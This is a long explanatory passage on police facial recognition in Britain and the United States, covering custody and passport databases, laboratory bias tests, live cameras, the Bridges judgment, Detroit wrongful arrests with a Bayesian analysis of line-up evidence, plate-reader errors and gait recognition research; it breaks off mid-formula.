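An arrest is enough to put someone's photograph in the PND's gallery. In 2012 the High Court ruled that police should not keep the photographs of people they had arrested but never charged. The government replied that there were too many to delete. Estimates of how many remain differ widely. Computer Weekly reports that Brian Plastow, the Scottish biometrics commissioner, wrote of "hundreds of thousands", while Fraser Sampson, then his counterpart for England and Wales, thought in 2023 that there were "probably several million". The 2026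 inspection again found forces holding custody photographs that they should have deleted.

Custody photographs are at least police records, whereas people supply passport photographs for 1:1 checks at the border. When police search the passport database for a face from CCTV, they compare it with the photographs of everyone who has ever applied for a passport.

In October 2023 Chris Philp, then the policing minister, announced that police would routinely search passport photographs to identify suspects from CCTV footage. The database covers more than 45 million people, according to The Record's *UK passport database to be used to identify suspects from CCTV footage*. Philp said that police already had the authority to search it and "should be doing that now". He hoped that within two years officers would be able to search passport, custody and immigration photographs together by pressing one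 button. The announcement followed complaints from shop owners about theft. Police had identified no suspect in more than 54% of the shoplifting cases reported in the previous year.

Police had already run some face searches of the passport database: 2 in 2020 and 417 in 2023, according to figures that campaigners obtained under freedom of information law. Big Brother Watch, one of the campaign groups, put the passport and immigration collections together at about 150 million images, roughly eight times as many as the PND holds. Even the 2023 total is very small next to a quarter of a million custody searches a year. Police believed they had the authority all along, so the number probably stayed low because making a separate request was a nuisance. A single search button would remove the need for that request.

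Philp's two-year period ended in October 2025. In 2024, the UK government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's letter* had repeated the aim of "seamless searching of all image databases the police can access", where necessary and proportionate. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the Labour government that took office in July 2024 was still preparing to extend face searches to passport and immigration records.

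Ministers and campaigners have also argued over driving licence photographs. A clause in the Criminal Justice Bill of 2023 would have widened police access to drivers' records. It did not mention faces, but Philp told the committee examining the bill that it would allow face searches of licence photographs. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election. When a similar clause appeared in the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, ministers in the new government said that police did not search licence photographs in this way and that the clause was not meant to let them. Campaigners wanted the bill to ban such searches explicitly, because a later minister could take a different view.

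Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, objected that passport holders would become "part of secret police line ups" without consent or any way to refuse. However, a custody gallery can only suggest people whom police have arrested before, so innocent people with an old arrest bear the whole risk of a false match. A gallery of passport holders would spread that risk across the population and would more often contain the person police are looking for. But it would also be much larger, and the expected number of false matches grows with the size of the gallery unless police raise the match threshold.

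### How often the software picks the wrong face

The best evidence on false matches comes from *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. The NPL tested the PND's software, made by Cognitec, using pictures of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It placed one photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. It then searched for the volunteers with their other pictures, including selfies and phone snapshots. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

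To measure false matches, the laboratory ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed from the gallery, so every candidate was a stranger. The table shows how often these searches returned at least one candidate above the threshold. The top row shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the gallery.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
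|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Stranger returned, all searches | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
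| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for women who were not in the gallery returned a stranger about one time in ten if the woman was Black and about one time in a thousand if she was White. News reports emphasised this hundredfold ratio, but it is imprecise because it rests on 60 Black women and on a rate for White women that is barely above zero. The difference between the two rates is still far too large to be due to chance. At the same threshold, searches also returned a stranger more often for younger people, 5.2% of the time for those in their twenties compared with 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

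A false match harms the person in the gallery whom police may then investigate, not the unknown person in the CCTV still. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory therefore calculated who the wrong top candidates would be if the people police searched for had a similar demographic mix to those they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men would make up 27% of the wrong top candidates, although they account for 7% of the arrests the laboratory counted. Black women would make up 9%, against 1% of arrests, and white men 29%, against 69% of arrests.

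The system is probably less accurate in real searches than in this test. The volunteers' pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and CCTV stills are often far worse. The PND also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test gallery. However, a third of the test gallery was Black, and the PND probably holds a smaller share. That difference alone would leave fewer lookalikes for a Black woman's picture to match.

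The Home Office has refused to disclose which threshold police use, but it has said that at the police setting the software finds a person who is in the gallery in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate at thresholds of about 0.8 and below, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office described the same finding as showing bias in "a limited set of circumstances".

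### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police leaders learned of the NPL's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but also recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit".

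The size of that fall is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's results, in which raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven true matches in every hundred. Most of the lists that disappeared may have contained only strangers, in which case the police lost very little. Or the right person may score low when the CCTV image is poor, so that the higher threshold removed good leads as well. Both are probably true to some extent. Forces could have checked how many of the lost lists had contained a suspect whom other evidence later confirmed, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

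Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police council's documents record no wrongful arrests from PND searches up to November 2025, but they do not record how many people police questioned because of a false match.

Outsiders learned of the bias late. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard of it only a week or so before 5 December 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two elected police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, concluded that forces had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*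 reports that the ICO has since audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part.

The police responded by reissuing their training and guidance. The Home Office asked for the inspection that reported in November 2026 and bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's tests on that algorithm reports that, at some settings, it is accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. The bias was therefore avoidable, and a newer version of the old software might also have reduced it. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's later algorithms did better in NIST's tests. The Home Office first expected the replacement to be in use in 2026 but now says forces can start using it in 2027. At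 the present rate, police will have run more than half a million searches on the old software between the warning and the replacement.

### Live cameras

A retrospective search compares one unknown face with millions of known ones, while live facial recognition compares thousands of passers-by with a watchlist of known faces. A camera on a van or a post films the street, and software computes an embedding for each face and compares it with the watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

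The rules come mainly from the College of Policing, which writes national guidance for England and Wales. Police may put people on a watchlist if they are suspects, missing or vulnerable, or if a court has issued a warrant for them. They may also add people they reasonably suspect are about to commit an offence. A superintendent or more senior officer must approve such an entry. Police must immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match.

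The deletion requirement covers the embedding, but ordinary video from the same camera can last longer. In the deployments that led to the Bridges case, discussed below, South Wales Police deleted unmatched embeddings immediately but kept the video for 31 days. An officer who needed to identify someone in that video could run a retrospective search on a still from it.

Live recognition has become much more accurate. An early study of the Metropolitan Police's trials found that four out of five matches were wrong. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) later tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces used. Computer Weekly reports that, at a threshold of 0.6, the system falsely matched about one passer-by in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000, and one in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups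 at that setting. At 0.58 and below, according to ID Tech, Black people were more likely to trigger a false alert.

The Metropolitan Police's live street cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false. That is 0.5% of alerts, or 0.0003% of the faces scanned. Police usually quote the smaller figure, but the larger one is more useful to an officer deciding whether to trust an alert. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner whom the cameras wrongly identified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He took the force to court.

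Accuracy figures for one company's software do not apply to another's. Essex Police said publicly that it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Campaigners noticed that the number came from tests of NEC's software, while Essex used Corsight's, whose scores mean something different. Essex later paused its live cameras. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the NPL has since tested the Corsight system and found that it picked out 89% of the people on the watchlist.

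A correct alert often leads to no arrest. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching their orders or notification requirements. The other 79 were presumably keeping to their conditions. A watchlist can therefore include people who are not wanted for anything, though police may well want to check on them.

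Police are also extending face search beyond vans and wanted suspects. In a Metropolitan Police pilot described in CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), about 100 officers can photograph a person with a phone and compare the picture with about a million custody photographs. They have to explain why but do not need the person's permission. In October 2026 the Home Office set out how it would use live cameras for administrative immigration enforcement. In The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warns that mistakes in immigration records could cause the cameras to flag people wrongly. Better face recognition would not prevent that, because the camera would have correctly matched the person to a record that was wrong.

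### Croydon and Norwich

The government's preferred evidence comes from Croydon, in south London, where the Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the pilot with 173 arrests, about one a day, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

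The arrests are good evidence that the cameras found wanted people, although police would have caught some of them anyway. The drop in recorded offences is much weaker evidence that the cameras reduced crime. It is based on comparing one place with itself a year earlier, which cannot separate the effect of the cameras from other changes that year, such as the number of officers on patrol or the general trend across London. The earlier period may also have included live recognition, which the force had already used in Croydon by early 2024. A better test would follow several similar town centres, choose at random which get cameras first, and check whether offenders had moved to neighbouring streets.

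Norfolk police first used live face recognition in November 2026, in Norwich. The cameras scanned more than 7,000 people and matched none, according to *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter that summarises local reporting. London's figures from 2024–25 imply roughly one correct alert for every 1,600 faces, which would have meant about four in Norwich. The watchlist may have been shorter than London's, or fewer wanted people may live in or visit Norwich. The software could also have missed someone without anybody noticing.

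On an ordinary day, as this deployment shows, police check thousands of people against a list and find none of them on it. That does not prove that the cameras are useless, just as 173 arrests do not prove that they reduce crime. The government argues that arrests per face scanned are the wrong measure, because the cameras also deter and disrupt crime. That may be so, but the case for deterrence then depends on comparisons like Croydon's.

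### The Bridges judgment

Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest the next year. He sued, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of his five grounds. It held that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force had not properly assessed the effect on people's data protection rights or done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias.

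The court rejected Bridges's claim that the scanning was disproportionate. He had argued that the court should consider everyone the cameras scanned. The judges replied that this was not "a question of simple multiplication", and that a very slight intrusion "cannot become weightier simply because other people are also affected".

That reasoning is easiest to accept for a van that visits a street once. Each of several thousand people briefly loses a little privacy, and adding up their losses does not make any one of them worse off. Fixed cameras such as Croydon's raise a different question, because they can scan the same commuter twice a day for months. The court did not have to weigh many observations of one person, which are the concern of the mosaic theory described earlier. Immediate deletion is a strong answer to that concern as long as police keep doing it, because they cannot build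 a history of someone's movements from embeddings they no longer have.

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee read the judgment as a decision about one force that exposed "fundamental deficiencies" in the law, and called for an act of Parliament. The government disagreed, replying that the judges had accepted published police policies as a sufficient form of law, and that the College of Policing had filled the gaps in 2022 by setting out who could go on a watchlist and where police could use the cameras. Both readings are fair, because the court did not require a statute and the police largely write the rules that now bind them.

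### The planned law

The government has since come to support legislation. On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, it announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code of practice and use only software that had passed independent tests for bias. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

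Ministers also promised a law under which police could use face recognition only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". Almost any busy high street would probably meet this test, so the limits will depend on how the law defines "wanted". Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* that she would not expect police to use the cameras to find someone with an unpaid parking fine.

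The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says only that the government "intends to introduce" a statutory framework. Until Parliament passes one, police will continue to rely on their common law powers, data protection and human rights law, and the College's guidance. In the meantime, they are tripling the number of live recognition vans with £11 million of public money.

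The police and the government present live cameras as a faster way of doing what officers have always done, standing in a crowd and looking for wanted people. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compares them to fingerprints and DNA. Big Brother Watch (2023) calls the cameras "suspicionless mass surveillance that turns us into walking ID cards". The comparison with an officer holds after an alert, when a person decides whether to stop someone. It is much less convincing on scale, because no officer could remember 10,000 faces and compare them with everyone who passes.

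Critics disagree about the remedy. In a response to the consultation, Gikay (2026) notes that the lawyer Matthew Ryder proposed a ban in public places in 2022, while others, including Fussey and Daragh Murray, want a moratorium. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports a more limited request from digital rights groups, which sent the Home Office a list of minimum protections in June 2026. A ban on live cameras alone would not affect retrospective search, for which police keep millions of people's photographs for years and the existing software has a worse record of bias than the live systems.

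## A wrongful arrest in Detroit: how errors pass through linked records

British police must look for other evidence before they act on a face match. The Michigan State Police printed a similar warning on the report that led Detroit officers to arrest Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had nothing to do with. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. Detectives did look for and find a second piece of evidence, but it was nearly worthless because it came from the same footage as the face match.

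Many of the details below come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the ACLU filed for Williams, and from the reports of two experts his lawyers hired. These sources draw on police records and sworn testimony. The city settled without admitting liability.

### From the shop to the driveway

On 2 October 2018 a man in a St Louis Cardinals cap spent two minutes in a Shinola shop in Detroit and left with five watches. The cameras filmed him mostly from behind. In the few frames that show his face, he is far below the camera and the brim of his cap shades his features. A salesperson had talked to him for about 25 seconds in good light, but according to the complaint, detectives never took a statement from anyone who was there.

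Nobody worked on the case for five months. In March 2019 a detective asked for a face search, and Detroit's intelligence unit passed the request to the state police. King (2023) describes the search in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. An analyst cropped one of three stills and searched about 49 million images, including arrest photographs and photographs from current and expired driving licences. Two programs, from Rank One Computing and NEC, each returned 243 candidates; they always return either 243 or none. An FBI system returned no candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams was ninth on Rank One's list, but he was not on NEC's.

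Williams's current licence photograph was also in the gallery, but neither program listed it. That should have raised doubts about the match, because if he had been the man in the still, a recent picture of him ought to have scored about as well as an old one. The classifier described earlier uses this kind of discrepancy to spot lookalikes.

The analyst compared the two faces by eye and found several features that seemed consistent, but rated the still "poor" and noted that the hairline, ears, eyebrows, jawline and overall face shape were not visible. A supervisor approved the match within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit gave one name, without the similarity score or the rest of the 486 candidates, and detectives did not ask for either.

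Donald Bussa, the detective who took over in May, tried to arrange a photo line-up with someone who had been in the shop, but Shinola did not want to make its staff appear in court. In July he instead showed the line-up to a security contractor who had only watched the footage. Detectives had told her that face recognition had produced a suspect. She compared a still from the video with six photographs, including the one from Williams's current licence. Bussa stayed in the room and knew which photograph was Williams's.

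She took seven minutes to choose Williams. Correct choices tend to be quick, according to Kovera's *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023). In the studies it reviews, the best cut-off between fast, accurate choices and slow, inaccurate ones was never later than 36 seconds. But comparing pictures side by side probably takes longer than recognising a face from memory, so the seven minutes may be weaker evidence of a mistake than they seem.

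Bussa wrote the warrant request that day. It reported a face recognition "hit" and an identification, but left out that the contractor had never seen the thief. A magistrate approved the request in August. In September Detroit adopted a policy against using face recognition for non-violent thefts, but officers still acted on the warrant.

On 9 January 2020 Detroit police handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When investigators showed him the still, he held it up beside his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

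Other records suggested that Williams was not the thief. His lawyers say he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police suspected the same thief of stealing from other shops, and the number plate they had from those thefts had no connection to Williams. Bussa did not check where Williams had been, and the warrant request did not mention the plate.

### Why the second check agreed with the first

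Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change the probability that a suspect is guilty. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if he is the thief) ÷ P(evidence if he is not)

The odds before the evidence are the prior, the two probabilities are the likelihoods, and the odds after the evidence are the posterior. The calculation for John and Joseph Moore in the van case used the same rule.

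As a prior, we can use a rough guess by James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, that face recognition used by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". That gives a lead from a face search a 4% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 24. The table shows how different pieces of evidence would change that figure.

| New evidence | Chance if he is the thief | Chance if he is not | Odds multiplied by | Probability after |
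|---|---|---|---|---|
| His phone was elsewhere | 5% | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| His phone was near the shop | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 98% |
| Line-up choice, mistakes spread evenly | 67% | 3.8% | 18 | 42% |
| Line-up choice, all mistakes fall on him | 67% | 38% | 1.8 | 7% |
| Line-up choice, equally likely either way | same | same | 1 | 4% |

The phone figures are invented, on the assumption that a thief might leave his phone at home and that an innocent man would rarely be near that shop at that moment. The location of a man's phone does not depend on what his face looks like, so a phone record can correct or confirm the result of the face search.

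The line-up figures come from an experiment by Megreya and Burton, which Kovera describes. People compared a live person with ten photographs. When the photographs included that person, 66.9% chose correctly, and when they did not, 37.8% still chose someone. If those mistakes are spread evenly across ten strangers, each has a 3.8% chance of being chosen, so a choice is fairly strong evidence that the photograph shows the live person.

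But a suspect from a face search is not just any stranger. The software picked him out of millions of pictures because he resembled the thief. The probability of both events, if he is innocent, is

P(match and choice) = P(match) × P(choice, given the match)

and the last term is much larger than the chance that a witness would choose a random innocent man. Detroit's detectives made this worse by taking the other five photographs from a stock of saved pictures, so Williams probably looked more like the thief than any of them did. If all the mistakes fall on him, the line-up raises the probability from 4% to only 7%. A detective who treated the choice as independent would put it at 42%.

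Telling the contractor about the match may have removed even that small gain. In an experiment by Malpass and Devine, also in Kovera's report, students who had watched a staged act of vandalism viewed a line-up without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was present, 78% of the students chose somebody, compared with 33% when they were told he might not be. Police learn nothing from a witness's choice if the witness is as likely to choose a lookalike as the thief.

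The contractor, the analyst and the supervisor were all judging whether Williams looked like a man in blurred footage, and they were considering him only because software had already found a resemblance. Adding reviewers catches careless mistakes, but it does much less to prevent the misidentification of a stranger who really does look like the suspect. The same limit applies to the two officers who check each match in Britain.

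### Detroit's new rules

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), also changed how the city's police use face searches.

Officers may no longer arrest anyone or request a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. They also need independent evidence, such as phone data or DNA. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect. Only people who saw the offender in person may view a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which photograph shows the suspect and must not mention face recognition.

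Under other rules, police may run face searches only for serious violent crimes and the most serious kind of home break-in, which would have ruled out the Williams search because the crime was shoplifting. Police start with a system that includes arrest photographs and need a supervisor's approval before asking the state police to search the state database. The report on a lead must state how many other pictures of the candidate the database holds and when each was taken, which would have drawn attention to the missing current licence photograph.

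Under the new policy, a line-up may not contain an image "derived from facial recognition". Read literally, this rule would have allowed the licence photograph that the contractor chose, because the software had never returned it. Officers should also avoid using close lookalikes as fillers (the other people in the line-up), but Kovera had complained that the fillers looked too little like the thief. The requirement for independent evidence is therefore the most important protection.

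The city also agreed to audit arrests that followed face searches since 2017, and to notify prosecutors of any that independent evidence did not support. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

The ACLU of Maryland says that in most known wrongful arrests, police had been warned that a match was only a lead. Metro Times reports that Detroit police arrested two other people after faulty matches, even under policies that allowed a match only as a tip. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department says that after the Williams arrest it introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs. But three people who compare the same two pictures can all make the same mistake, so their judgments are not independent.

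### The known cases

By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition were known in the United States, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. An earlier count in Franklin Observer's *After a Bad Start in Boston in 2013* was seven. The true number is almost certainly higher, because a case becomes known only if somebody finds out that police ran a face search and shows that the match was wrong. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases without knowing how many arrests follow face searches.

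Police sometimes ignored obvious differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. Franklin Observer describes a man who spent a week in jail in a Louisiana case although he was 40 pounds lighter than the thief on the footage. Detroit police held a woman for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, Detroit police jailed Michael Oliver for more than two days after a search with a distorted still from a phone video. Bussa was the detective in that case too. Police arrested Oliver on 31 July 2019, the day Bussa asked prosecutors for a warrant against Williams.

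Williams and Oliver are both Black, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) says that Black people are more likely to be misidentified. About a dozen cases are too few to measure that risk, but the British laboratory results also suggest it is higher for Black people. The ACLU of Michigan says that line-ups based on face matches led to every wrongful arrest from this technology in Detroit.

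In some newer cases, the person arrested lived far from the crime. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used the face recognition match to discount his alibi. A detective working from local tips would rarely suspect someone so distant, but a search of a large gallery can easily return such a person. The distance should make police more doubtful of the match, and it makes an alibi easier to check.

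US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children at home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint accuses police of treating an uncorroborated face recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest. CaraComp lists bank records, phone location and witnesses as checks police should make before an arrest, and reports that such records cleared her.

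A federal judge in Kentucky has let a lawsuit over a face recognition match continue. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling does not settle what counts as corroboration. A judge who did not know how police had chosen the suspect might accept a line-up like the one in Detroit.

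### Mistaken stops from number-plate readers

Plate readers cause similar mistakes, but officers can usually check a plate in seconds. In Aurora, Colorado, police stopped Brittany Gilliam after a plate reader flagged her car as stolen. The Innocence Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the Norfolk drivers, says that officers ordered Gilliam, her daughter, her sister and her nieces out at gunpoint and handcuffed them. The alert was for a motorcycle with Montana plates, but Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. The family settled for $1.9 million in 2024.

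The camera had probably read the license plate correctly. The mistake was in the database join, which seems to have matched the plate number without checking the issuing state or the type of vehicle. An officer who compared the alert with the car would have noticed both differences before drawing a gun.

In other stops the camera misread the plate. San Francisco officers surrounded Denise Green at gunpoint in 2009 because a plate reader had misread a 3 as a 7, and nobody checked her plate for twenty minutes. After a misread in Toledo, Ohio, in 2024, a police dog badly injured Brandon Upchurch's arm. He could no longer work as a forklift driver and lost his job, then his home. Flock says its accuracy is in the high 90s, while a security research firm found a 10% error rate in 2021. Most misreads match nothing on a hotlist and harm nobody, but across millions of reads even a small share can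 produce many false alerts.

A correct plate read can also mislead if the record behind it is out of date. In Jackson Township, Ohio, police detained Michael Smith because his plate was still listed in connection with a missing child whom Cleveland police had already found.

Searches for cars near a crime most resemble the Williams case, because police start with a description and look for someone who fits it. After a drive-by shooting involving a Dodge Charger, Detroit officers looked up Chargers recorded in the area. They handcuffed Isoke Robinson and impounded her car for three weeks, although a camera had recorded it two miles from the shooting and it had working fog lights, which the attacker's car lacked. Many innocent people drive Chargers within two miles of any place in Detroit, so the camera record should barely have changed the odds that her car was involved. The record was weak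 evidence, though it was independent, unlike the phone in the table.

### Records that clear people

Supporters of linked records can fairly reply that the same data also clears people, as in Chrisanna Elser's case. In 2025 an officer in Columbine Valley, Colorado, issued her a summons for package theft. He had plate-reader footage of her truck nearby and a doorbell video of someone who looked roughly like her. She had driven there to see her tailor, and her truck's GPS log and dashboard camera supported her account. Better use of existing records would probably have prevented most of the arrests described here.

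However, somebody has to look for those records. The officer refused to watch Elser's video, and she spent days collecting evidence before police reviewed the case and dropped the charge. Osorio also had to prove that he was somewhere else. A face search or a hotlist gives police a suspect, but it does not alert them when another database places that suspect across town. The known cases also overstate how reliably records clear people, since someone with no GPS log or receipt may never prove that an arrest was wrongful.

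Another reply is that human witnesses make serious mistakes without software, and the evidence for this is strong. Kovera reports that mistaken eyewitnesses featured in 52 of the first 62 American cases in which DNA freed a convicted person. Among nearly 17,000 real witnesses, close to 40% of those who picked someone from a line-up chose a filler, whom police knew to be innocent. Good face recognition is far more accurate than that on sharp photographs. A ban that made police rely more on eyewitnesses could lead to more wrongful arrests, depending on how often police would otherwise have used face search well.

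Detroit's police used software to choose the suspect and then asked a person to confirm the choice, so the software did not replace a fallible witness. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) defines an eyewitness as somebody who has seen an event and testifies from memory, which excludes the Shinola contractor. A real eyewitness who picks out a suspect found through fingerprints adds new evidence, even if witnesses are often wrong. Long before face recognition, several witnesses could agree and still be wrong. Five identified Kirk Bloodsworth, whom DNA later cleared.

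Records can also help innocent people, which complicates the case for deleting them quickly. Detroit police ran the face search five months after the theft and arrested Williams ten months after that. If a plate reader had recorded his drive home, a 30-day limit would have erased the record long before he became a suspect. Under the British 12-month rule, the detective could still have found it when he took over the case. Williams could not have asked anyone to save it, because he did not know about the theft until officers came to his house.

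## Recognition without a clear face: gait, body shape and clothing

The shop camera in Detroit filmed the thief mostly from behind, so the state police had only a few frames of his face to search with. The rest of the two-minute video showed his build, his clothes and the way he moved. Software can now compare those too, even when people wear masks, face away or stand too far off for a readable face. It is much less reliable than face recognition with a good photograph.

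Gait recognition identifies people from video of how they walk and, in practice, also uses body shape. Some of the best public evidence on it comes from Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range (BRIAR), a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) gives the programme's aim as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from watchtowers and drones. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes test footage taken from up to 1,000 metres away and from drones up to 400 metres above the ground.

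With IARPA's support, Liu and colleagues built FarSight, a system for BRIAR, and tested it on 424 people. The test compared outdoor clips with a gallery of good indoor pictures and video of those people. The results pool clips from many distances, so they do not show how well the system works at the full 1,000 metres.

### From a walking figure to a match

FarSight first finds each person in each frame. Its main detector sometimes mistook a traffic cone for a person, so the system keeps a detection only if another detector also finds a person there. It then follows each person from frame to frame. If one walker passes behind another, a simple tracker can swap the two and attribute everything afterward to the wrong person. To prevent this, FarSight stores a description of small patches of each body and compares anyone who reappears with it.

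The system also tries to sharpen faces blurred by moving air. This only slightly reduced the share of people the system missed in open-set face searches, from 52.4% to 49.9%. Sharpening can also add false facial detail, so a classifier assesses whether each clip is likely to benefit.

The next step is to extract a description of the walker. Many gait programs use silhouettes, which are black-and-white outlines of the body in each frame. Silhouettes leave out the colour and pattern of clothes, but a long coat or a different camera angle changes their shape. Other programs estimate where the joints are and track them as a moving stick figure. In *Watch Where You Move*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that joint positions are less affected by changes in clothes or camera angle, but leave out body shape, which also helps to tell people apart.

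FarSight uses a large vision model, a network that has learned general visual features from a huge collection of pictures. It divides each picture of the walker into 512 small squares and computes a description of each. Further layers discard the background, keep the person's build and smooth away fine detail such as a shirt's pattern. The output is an embedding of 8,192 numbers, compared with 512 for a face. As in a face search, the software then ranks the people in the gallery by how similar their embeddings are to the walker's.

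FarSight's embeddings of one person's face, gait and body shape take up about 41 kilobytes in total. Embeddings for a million people would fit on a cheap memory stick, so storage costs would not stop anyone from keeping them for a whole city.

Some gait recognition programs make little use of motion. GaitSet (2019) treats the frames of a walk as an unordered set and relies on the pose in each one to show where it belongs in the stride. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) describes a test in which people moved in clearly distinctive ways, yet the video models still relied on appearance unless the researchers suppressed it. A program that has mostly learned to recognise a person's coat lacks the advantage usually claimed for gait, which is that a walk is harder to change than a coat, and anyone trying to avoid recognition is likely to change coats.

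### Fusing scores by image quality

A system with separate programs for face, gait and body shape must combine three scores for each person in the gallery. A crude rule for combining them can be less accurate than one program alone. In *FusionAgent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several rules on surveillance video in which faces were often unclear. Taking the highest score from three programs missed 97.4% of people in open-set searches, because the face program's unreliable scores overrode the useful ones. One of the three, which compares bodies and clothes, missed 67.8% by itself.

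FarSight avoids this by estimating how far to trust the face. A small network examines the image and produces a weight w, from 0 for a useless face to 1 for a clear one. In simplified form, the system then calculates

combined score = w × A + (1 − w) × B

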